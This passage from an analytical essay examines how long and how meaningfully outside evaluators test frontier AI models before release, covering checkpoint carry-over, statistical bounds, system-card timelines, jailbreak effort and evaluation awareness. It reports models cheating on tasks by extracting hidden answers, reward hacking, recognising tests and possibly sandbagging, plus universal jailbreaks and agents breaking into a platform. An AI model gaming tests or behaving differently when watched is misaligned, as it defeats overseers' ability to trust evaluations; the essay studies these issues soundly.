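That ranking depends on the assumed shares. If findings on the early checkpoint carried over at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the first lab would have 11.2 effective days and be slightly ahead. The two labs tie at 0.48, and no one could justify an estimate precise enough to distinguish 0.48 from 0.5. The counts of active days are much more reliable because they don't depend on the shares. Nobody tested on 13 of the first lab's 30 weekdays, and only 3 of its active days went to the model it released.

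The calculation works best for one risk and one team at a time. It also needs a cutoff at the release decision, because later days could otherwise count in full even though their results came too late to affect it. Days are still a crude unit, because the same staff get less done per day under a tight usage limit.

Even a day with full credit may not produce a usable result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to measure its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) when it left those attempts out.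 METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and relied partly on OpenAI's other test scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The carry-over share was 1.0, and more days on the same tests would not obviously have helped.

### What a clean record can prove

Padding also weakens statistical claims, and here the loss is easier to calculate. Suppose testers try *n* times to make a model do something forbidden, and it never does. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

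(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If 2,700 of those trials were on an early checkpoint whose results do not carry over, only 300 count and the bound rises to 1%, though the lab could still truthfully report 3,000 trials without a failure. Over a million similar attempts after release, the first bound allows for up to 1,000 failures and the second for up to 10,000.

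Partial carry-over fits into the same calculation, which gives the share a more exact meaning. Suppose there is good reason to think that the released model fails at most *k* times as often as the early checkpoint. Each early trial is then worth 1/*k* of a trial on the released model, and the bound becomes

3 / (300 + 2,700/*k*)

A share of 0.3 corresponds to a *k* of about 3.3, so the 3,000 trials count as 1,110 and the bound is 0.27%. To claim this share, a lab would have to argue that its later training at most roughly tripled the failure rate. Outsiders could at least dispute that argument.

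The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what people will try after release. If the 3,000 prompts are 300 questions with ten wordings each, and the model responds the same way to all ten, the lab has in effect run only 300 trials, even if it ran every prompt on the final model. Repeating old questions is therefore another way to fill testing days without learning much.

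### What early access is good for

Testers still benefit from starting before the final model is ready. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. They can do much of that work on an early checkpoint. Suppose an evaluator gets five days with the final model and would need two of them to repair its software. If it makes the repairs on an earlier version, it can test the final model for all five days instead of three, even if none of its findings about the earlier version carry over. The carry-over share does not measure this benefit. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are versions available earlier and similar enough to the one the lab will release.

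Early findings also arrive while the lab can still act on them. If testers discover in the second week that a model helps with a dangerous experiment, the lab can change the model's training, but a day before launch it may only have time to add a filter. The formula works worst here, because a finding about a flaw that the lab then repairs completely does not carry over at all, even though it may be the most useful result of the evaluation. The lab still needs a test of the repaired model.

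An AI model can also cause harm before its public release, while it is still inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer and a test before sale makes sense. METR therefore wants AI models tested earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same case after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Apollo argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside a lab with continuing access, but that doesn't invalidate its point about timing. Findings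 on a checkpoint count in full when the question is whether that checkpoint is safe for a lab's own staff to use.

So a measure that did not count early days could do harm. annawang sees a related risk in rules that bar a lab from training its next checkpoint until it has finished testing the current one, because developers would then select fewer checkpoints to test.

### Why the carry-over share is hard to estimate

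Testers could estimate the share by running the same tests on both versions, but that takes time with the final model, which a lab with a padded window has not given them. The comparison also needs a large sample. Suppose the early checkpoint fails in 1% of trials and the final model in 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 2,300 trials on each version. Once they have run that many on the final model, they have less need of the early results.

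The scores are also unstable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprising variance in a safety benchmark after seemingly trivial changes to the setup for fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning can change with the choice of benchmark or of the evaluator that judges the answers. Two checkpoints may therefore look similar on one test and different on another, so a lab that wants its early results to count can pick the test that favors them without falsifying anything.

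There is better evidence that safety can get worse with more training. *SafeGene* (2026) compared models from five families before and after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, and found that attacks often had a higher success rate after fine-tuning. But this fine-tuning imitates what customers do to a finished model, whereas a lab's last rounds of training usually include work on safety. The result is a reason not to assume that good behavior carries over through further training, but it can't be used to estimate how much safety changes between a lab's own checkpoints.

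One number per checkpoint is too simple, because some findings carry over to the final model better than others. If testers show that an early version can help someone break into a network, the final model probably can too, because further training generally adds skill. A finding that the early version can't do this is weaker evidence, because the final model might have learned how. Most capability findings from a weak checkpoint are of this second kind. The pattern may reverse for safeguards, because the lab may have since blocked an attack that worked on the early version.

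Late training can also change how a model responds to the test itself. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a grader rewards its successes. As this training progressed, models could increasingly favor what the grader would reward over what users had asked for. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, describes a rise in evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These are different models, not checkpoints of one, so the figures don't show how fast awareness grows during a training run. But if it grows at all, a final model could match the early checkpoint's safety score because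 it recognized the test, and the lab would take the match as proof that its early results carried over.

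## What system cards and evaluators' reports show

Outsiders usually can't calculate effective days for a real release, because labs rarely publish access logs or run the same tests on early and final versions. They can still compare the testing period a lab or evaluator reported with what either disclosed about days worked and versions tested. In most of the cases below, the reported period is longer than the documented testing of the released model.

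The most complete collection of dates is miclchen's partly machine-generated post. It contains at least one error, crediting a finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Stein et al." when the paper is by Charnock and colleagues. Its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). METR confirms that it received GPT-4.5 a week before release, and in its GPT-5 report, it dates first access to four weeks before release. The table's GPT-5.6 Sol entry also comes from METR. The remaining figures rely on passages that miclchen quotes from system cards and evaluators' reports. CAISI is the earlier name of the US government's testing center.

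| Model and release | Outside tester | Reported length | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red teamers | Early March to late June 2024 | About six weeks came after launch |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR had the smaller o1-mini for 12 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Possibly the same period |
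| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Access began 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch | An early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Preliminary findings 10 days after the first checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Began 11 days before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
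| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | An early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Cyber sessions on "multiple days" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | Access 12 days before launch | Two checkpoints, no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | METR | None given | The final checkpoint |

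### Days spent on other versions

The gap is clearest for GPT-4.5. OpenAI wrote that METR had "an earlier checkpoint" for seven days, and METR's account agrees. None of those documented days were spent on the version OpenAI released, so their value depends entirely on how well the results carried over to it.

Only about ten weeks of GPT-4o's nearly four-month testing campaign came before launch. miclchen inferred that figure from the dates. It describes the campaign as a whole, so one tester may have had the model for ten weeks and another for a few days, and much of the work may have gone to early snapshots. METR's report on GPT-4o came out on August 7, twelve weeks after launch, according to the dated list in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

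OpenAI's o1 models raise a different problem, because two of them launched together. METR received o1-mini on August 28, 2024, and o1-preview on September 3, and it stopped testing both on September 9. OpenAI released them on September 12. Counting from METR's first access to the launch gives 15 days, but METR had six days to test o1-preview.

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period in different units, since three weeks contain 15 working days, but this is a guess. If the figures conflict, the lab gave the lower one, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it were inflating its testing time.

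GPT-5 has one of the fullest timelines. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and sent OpenAI preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7, 28 days after METR first got access. That is exactly 20 business days, the figure in the EU Code published that month. METR delivered its preliminary results within 17 weekdays and described the evaluation as lasting three weeks, only about a week less than the time from first access to release. If METR had stopped testing by August 1, that last week was padding in the strict sense, but it also gave OpenAI time to act on the results, as a good schedule should. A larger uncertainty is how much of the three weeks METR spent on the version that OpenAI released, since miclchen's timeline dates only the first checkpoint.

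A team at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also spent "several weeks" attacking multiple GPT-5 checkpoints, using more than 70 experts. Another outside team had two weeks to test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A company or a journalist could truthfully say that GPT-5's outside testing lasted two, three or four weeks.

### Weeks with a few days of testing in them

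For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic disclosed both the length of CAISI's testing window and the minimum time spent red-teaming. As quoted by miclchen, CAISI had "a one-week window, which included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". If the window was five working days, CAISI spent at least 40% to 60% of them red-teaming. It may have spent other days on preparation or analysis, which also count as testing, so the share of days spent testing could be higher.

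Anthropic was less specific about Claude Opus 4.6. It reports that CAISI's biology tests had "a one-week window", but not how many days of it CAISI spent testing. It also reports one week for the cyber tests, but describes them in more detail. CAISI had the model attempt hundreds of hacking challenges and help human experts with real tasks, in sessions that "spanned multiple days" and uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. The two assessments may have used the same week, and Anthropic does not claim a total of two weeks.

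Outside groups with the same access window can do very different amounts of testing. Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro says that outside groups had access for "a number of weeks", and that some worked full-time while others worked one to three days a week. If access lasted four weeks, a full-time group would have put in 20 working days and a one-day-a-week group only 4.

UK AISI reported spending only three working days testing whether an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no instance of sabotage. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. UK AISI therefore cautioned that the model might behave differently in real use. It also cautioned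 that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. This is the clearest statement in any of these cases about whether findings carried over to the released model, although Anthropic doesn't describe how UK AISI checked. If the check was sound, UK AISI's three days of testing gave better evidence about the released model than METR's seven days on GPT-4.5, at least on the narrow question UK AISI asked.

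SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. That period included six weekdays, so an even split would have left three for each checkpoint. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI received an early snapshot on a Monday, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. Anthropic described "fairly short notice" and "very rapid turnaround". Charnock and colleagues give the outside testers' time as "less than a week" in a footnote and as one week in the main text. Both are defensible, depending on whether one counts the time testers had access or the time they spent evaluating.

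### Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo had access to Claude Opus 4.6 before release but produced almost no evidence about its safety. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another on Monday, January 26. It released the model on February 5, 12 days after Apollo first got access, but miclchen notes that Apollo indicated it had less time than that to test.

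In preliminary tests, Apollo found no flagrant cases of the model acting against its developers' intentions. The model often remarked on being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo said that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

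Lack of time was only part of the reason. Apollo's existing tests were not informative on a model that recognized them, so another week of the same tests would have added little. Enough time to design new tests might have helped, though Apollo did not say how long that would take. Oddly, Apollo saw high rates of such remarks, while UK AISI saw them in only 2.3% of interactions. The two organizations used different scenarios and possibly different checkpoints, and either could explain the gap.

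Anthropic printed Apollo's summary and called the engagement inconclusive, though a lab that wanted credit for outside testing would have had reason to play this down. It also left Apollo out of its list of independent assessments done before release, which named only CAISI and UK AISI. The 12 days would mislead only if someone listed them in a table of testing times without the outcome.

In another outside review, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers. METR first worked from a version dated February 11, six days after the model's launch, and published its review in March. METR was assessing Anthropic's arguments and evidence after launch, so its weeks of work should not count as pre-release testing.

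### Safeguards that changed after the tests

The released product also includes safeguards, which a lab may change late. In April 2026, OpenAI addressed a problem with GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking. It said its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak (jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards). But UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

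The red teamers who tested the fix came from outside OpenAI, so Transformer slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. But OpenAI ran the campaigns and reported their results. Even a month of UK AISI testing on the earlier configuration would not have independently verified the fix. An independent evaluator needed to test the final configuration, and a short retest might have been enough.

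### Testing inside the labs

Anthropic reports its in-house testing more by version and result than by date. According to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and the one for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots during training as well as the release candidate, and took the highest score any snapshot achieved on tests of dangerous capabilities. This is a sensible response to the carry-over problem, because a weak snapshot cannot lower the result.

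The drawback is that readers can't tell how much testing the released model received. Anthropic writes that results refer to the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise, but that many dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. Taken literally, the default would mean that CAISI spent its week testing the final version of Claude Opus 4.6. That would be a rare example of a stated testing period for a released model, but Anthropic does not name the version in its account of CAISI's work.

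Anthropic's card contains other signs of a tight schedule. The company's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing the model, analyze the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledges that a model with dangerous goals could use this role to influence its own evaluation, but thought the risk was small because it had found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also skipped 3 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, because of infrastructure and timing constraints.

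Time may also have affected one of the results. In an Anthropic trial, experts with access to a model wrote instructions for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Their average scores rose with the time allowed, from 0.50 in two days with Claude Opus 4 to 0.52 in three days with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.61 in four days with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Claude Opus 4.5, but noted that the trial conditions might partly explain the difference. Nobody could have detected this possible effect from the length of the testing window.

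### Models released since mid-2026

METR tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a version that had fewer restrictions, and could read the model's raw reasoning. It gave no dates and did not report how long it had access. The omission could reflect confidentiality or a choice about what to include. Like OpenAI's other outside assessors, METR needed the company's approval to publish. It says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

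OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's safeguard testing as "more intensive than for any earlier release" and reports more than 700,000 hours of chip time spent on automated searches for jailbreaks. That much computing would take about a month on 1,000 chips or three days on 10,000, so the figure gives an idea of the effort involved but not of how long testing lasted.

The end of the testing window has also become harder to define. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, and it continued testing during that preview. METR published its report on June 26, and OpenAI published its full system card on July 9. Counting testing time up to wider access, rather than to the start of the preview, would give a longer total that includes days when some customers were already using the model.

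The name GPT-5.6 later covered more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card dated August 6, describes updated versions for ChatGPT, while Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept the earlier ones. METR had tested the final checkpoint in June, but six weeks later a paying ChatGPT user who selected GPT-5.6 Sol got a different version. OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month, so a careful reader can match each test to the right one.

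OpenAI also staggered the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got it first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days". It was the first model OpenAI placed in its highest risk category for hacking. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use the model. A testing window for this model could therefore end at internal use, limited release or general release, and each would be relevant to a different question about safety.

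Anthropic has continued to use outside testers. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reports that METR's testing was consistent with its own conclusion about automated AI research, which was that the model remained well below the company's human engineers. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, it cites UK AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks.

METR's public list of reports is a poor guide to what METR has tested, since it has no separate report on Fable 5, which METR did test. The list has no reports between November 2025 and June 2026. The latest, dated September 22, 2026, is on Claude Opus 5.5. There are none on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, though METR may have tested some of these without publishing a report. METR also spent parts of 2026 on broader risk assessments with AI companies, which a table of pre-release windows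 would not include.

### Before and after April 2025

If public criticism changed labs' behavior, testing windows should look different after April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time. METR's evaluations of OpenAI models offer the best comparison, because the lab and the evaluator stay the same. METR had 6 days with o1-preview, 7 days with GPT-4.5, 15 days or three weeks with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

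These figures suggest an increase, but the largest proportional rise, from 7 days to at least 15, cannot have been a response to the newspaper story. METR published its o3 report on April 16, five days after the story, so it must have done most of the work before the criticism appeared. The window then grew for GPT-5 and shrank for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Five windows are also too few to rule out chance. With o3 counted as an earlier model at 15 days, the average window is about 9 days before the story and 17.5 days after it. If the lengths had nothing to do with the date, chance would produce a later average at least that high 20% of the time, because 2 of the 10 ways to pick two windows out of five average 17.5 days or more. If o3's window was 21 days, the figure is 30%. Even if both later windows had been longer than all the earlier ones, it would have been 10%, still above the usual 5% threshold.

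A real increase could also have other causes. GPT-5 was a major release, while METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an incremental one, so the lengths may reflect how novel each model was. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, gave another explanation in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, saying that greater access and better evaluation methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models.

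Some of those improvements are unrelated to testing time. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether METR's results might be misleading. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own. METR probably learned more per day about GPT-5 than about GPT-4.5, so comparing three weeks with one would understate the change.

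The reported testing periods for Anthropic's models show no lengthening. UK AISI got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days and tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. These figures are in different units, and all three date from after April 2025, so they include no earlier baseline. METR did most of its reported work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet "in a single week", but this doesn't supply a baseline either, because the sentence that miclchen quotes doesn't establish whether that week fell before or after release. METR published the report in April 2025, at least five weeks after the model came out.

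Comparing different kinds of testing windows can create a dramatic trend. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* compares "6+ months" for GPT-4 with "less than 1 week" for o3 and reports a reduction of more than 95%. Like the newspaper, it compares the length of a whole campaign with one team's time. METR alone worked on o3 for at least 15 days.

Reporting has not changed in a consistent direction either. METR's timelines for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max give dates for checkpoints and preliminary results, which is better than giving only a number of days. But METR had already published access dates for the o1 models in September 2024, and it gave none for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Anthropic reported a minimum number of days for CAISI's red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.5 but not for the biology tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Any effect of the criticism on reporting is too small or uneven to see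 in these cases.

### Missing windows and the question of intent

Published windows cover a small part of the testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, but miclchen's list has CAISI windows for only two models. Some of the evaluations took place after release and others were of models still unreleased, so not all would have a completed pre-release window. CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified settings, where publication is unlikely.

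The missing windows could be longer or shorter than the published ones. Evaluators often mention their time as a limitation, as METR did when it wrote that its work on o3 took "only three weeks". If they are more likely to report a window they consider too short, the published windows will be shorter than average. Labs have an incentive to do the opposite in their system cards, because a long window looks better. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

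None of these system cards, evaluators' reports or news stories documents a lab deliberately padding a testing window, and dates alone could not prove it. Apollo's 12 days with Claude Opus 4.6 are consistent with Anthropic wanting a longer window, but also with it simply sending a checkpoint as soon as it had one. Only internal messages or testimony from people involved in the schedule could establish the reason.

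The record contains some evidence against widespread padding. Among the dated windows after the EU Code appeared, only METR's access to GPT-5 reached 20 business days, and most were closer to a week. Labs trying to impress the public with long windows would probably have had longer ones. But most of this evidence comes from a time when labs had less to gain from long windows. miclchen's list ends with GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, two months before the American order gave labs a 30-day figure to point to.

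## Whether longer testing finds more

Many of the dated testing windows lasted about a week. If another three weeks would have found nothing new, padding would waste money but hide little, and nobody would need to protect the day count. There is better evidence on whether longer testing finds more than on padding, largely because UK AISI has published how its results change with effort.

### A discovery after two months

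In the best-known example, testers had GPT-4 for six months and found concerning capabilities only after two, according to TechBriefly (2025), which retells the Financial Times story. Windows Central calls the capabilities dangerous and attributes the account to one person familiar with the situation. Two months is about 42 working days, so testers working at the same pace would have missed these capabilities within the EU Code's 20 business days.

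This is weak evidence that longer testing finds more. Both accounts come from the same newspaper story, and neither identifies the capabilities. OpenAI may have supplied a stronger checkpoint in the meantime. The testers also had few ready-made tools in 2022. If a team spends eight weeks building a test and discovers something on the first day of running it, the next team to use that test could make the same discovery in a day.

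Still, late discoveries are to be expected if some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a particular flaw each day, and on average it takes them *τ* days. Their chance of finding it within *t* days is then

1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)

A flaw that takes one day to find on average has a 99% chance of being found in 5 days of testing. For a flaw that takes 40 days on average, the chance is 12% in 5 days, 39% in 20 and 78% in 60. Extending testing from 5 days to 20 barely raises the chance of finding the easy flaw but more than triples the chance of finding the hard one.

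### Hours needed to break a safeguard

UK AISI has measured how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. The experts tested two models released six months apart and needed 10 minutes for one and more than 7 hours for the other, about 40 times as long (UK AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report*, dated December 2025 by the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025).

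Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended topics. Basic attacks broke some other recent systems, and the same model was often much easier to break on other topics. In a public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A rule that set testing time by capability alone would therefore often allow too little or too much time for testing safeguards.

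Most of the figures from 2026 concern hacking. Those for GPT-5.5 come from The Decoder, those for Claude Fable 5 from SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, and those for GPT-5.6 from OpenAI.

| Model | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public bounty hunters | About 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
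| Claude Fable 5 | UK AISI | A few hours | Jailbreak for single questions |
| Claude Fable 5 | UK AISI | About two days | Extended to multi-step actions, but not to complete long tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

The hours don't form a trend, because the topics and the testers' access differed. UK AISI warned against reading its Fable 5 hours as a measure of robustness, because it worked in a "compressed testing window" and had to adapt its methods substantially. But in the Fable 5 tests, the same team got further with the same model in two days than in a few hours.

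Total hours can be a poor measure of how much testing finds. The bounty hunters made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours, or one every 36 seconds, but found less than UK AISI did in two days. UK AISI may have found more because of its skill, its access or both.

OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported in GPT-5.6, and UK AISI found more in the next round and expected further testing to turn up similar ones. A single attack may take only hours to find, but the testing window also has to leave time for the lab to fix the problem and for testers to try again.

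### How effort changes measured capability

The results of capability tests also depend on how much effort the testers put in. In one UK AISI experiment, staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave a leading model for cyber tasks. Its score rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing it had needed before. A team starting from scratch with only one week would probably have reported a lower score, though the experiment covered only one model and one kind of task.

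A larger computing budget has a similar effect. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and evaluators usually cap how many a model may use on each attempt. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which UK AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the cap added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, the paper describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling over 4.6 doublings.

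AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so an unchanged cap understates their abilities by a growing margin. But on HealthBench, a set of health questions, models stopped improving within their usual budgets.

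Testers can use more computing without taking more days, because many attempts can run at once. An attempt with 50 million tokens cost UK AISI about $10 on average, so running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000. A team with a small budget could report too low a score even after three months. But a single long attempt can't be split into parallel runs. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sustained vulnerability research over several days, and a test of that ability has to last several days too. The shortest useful testing period may therefore grow as models take on longer tasks.

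### The case for short windows

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its testing more efficient, and its later work supports that claim better. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the last reply, and graded the replies automatically. When it checked this method on GPT-5.5, the estimated rates of forbidden content typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 per 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. A person reading 500 replies a day would need 200 working days to read 100,000.

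The best universal jailbreak found by OpenAI's automated search let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the early safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that jailbreak no longer worked on any of the tasks.

Experience should also save testers time. Four private organizations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says such testers are "not starting from scratch" with each model because they have worked on earlier ones. Testers can also do some work before the new model is ready. For instance, two outside firms tested Fable 5's safeguards on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

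UK AISI's own figures support this case, since it found serious failures within hours or days. A well-prepared team might therefore learn more in one week than GPT-4's testers did in their first two months. Waiting can also harm safety. OpenAI argues that broad access lets defenders strengthen their systems while its models are still better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

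### How well that case holds up

The most direct test of automation is GPT-5.6, where UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round despite OpenAI's huge automated search. The comparison favors UK AISI because it could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies and live feedback on what the filters flagged. OpenAI gives no dates for the rounds, so some may have come before the automated search finished. But UK AISI still expected more jailbreaks at launch. The search helped OpenAI block the attacks it found but missed some important ones.

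Automated testing works best for measuring how often a model does something in ordinary use. It is less reliable when an attacker will look for the one approach nobody tried. That is a good reason to keep skilled people in the process, but a weaker reason to demand more days of testing, because those people often needed only hours.

Experience with a model family saves less testing work than one might expect, because old tests become too easy for new models. For one hacking test, OpenAI chose 63 challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had rarely solved, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them. The UK AI Security Institute's narrow cyber tasks take a person up to 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest ones almost every time. Another month of running those tasks would reveal little about what these models could do beyond them, so testers might learn much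 more by spending the month building harder ones.

Early testing is useful, but its results, good or bad, are weaker evidence about the final version. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that tested Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8, got the model to exploit a browser flaw after five days. Anthropic noted that the firm had used an earlier version of the safeguards. That qualification is fair, but it would apply equally if the firm had found no problems.

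Some problems also appear only when people use a model for real work. In mid-2026, OpenAI described an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways during limited, monitored use by staff, and the company's existing evaluations had missed this behavior. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, and that testing before release must be combined with close monitoring afterward. This supports gradual release more than long testing windows. But the staff found the behavior before any public release, so a period of monitored internal use can reveal problems that rerunning the tests would not.

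### When the model recognizes the test

Repeating a test reduces random error but not the bias that arises when a model recognizes the test and behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never in scenarios it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes 90% of the test scenarios. Testers will see misbehavior in about 0.2% of trials. Running ten times as many trials will make that estimate more precise, but it will still be about ten times too low.

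If the model recognizes every scenario as a test, the trials give no information about its behavior in use. The 3/*n* bound would keep falling as clean trials accumulated, but it would apply only to behavior under test. More trials would help if recognition were random, because the model would fail to recognize some of them. But when a test is repeated, the model is likely to notice the same clues each time.

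Discarding trials in which the model mentions being tested is only a partial remedy. Anthropic found significant evaluation awareness in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and reports that the models did not always say so. Apollo, which had already declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. It cautioned that the newer model might be less aware, or might just show its awareness less. Forkast reports that Apollo's figure for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort was 41.1%.

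A model can also recognize a test without understanding its purpose. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that guesses wrong may not hide the behavior testers are looking for, so a recognized test can still have some value. But testers with an extra week would probably learn more from new scenarios that resemble real work than from rerunning the old ones.

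### Seeing the model's reasoning

UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is the best evidence that access can matter more than testing time. UK AISI tested automated monitors that check for signs that a model is secretly doing something unwanted. Monitors given only the model's actions were much less reliable than those also given its reasoning.

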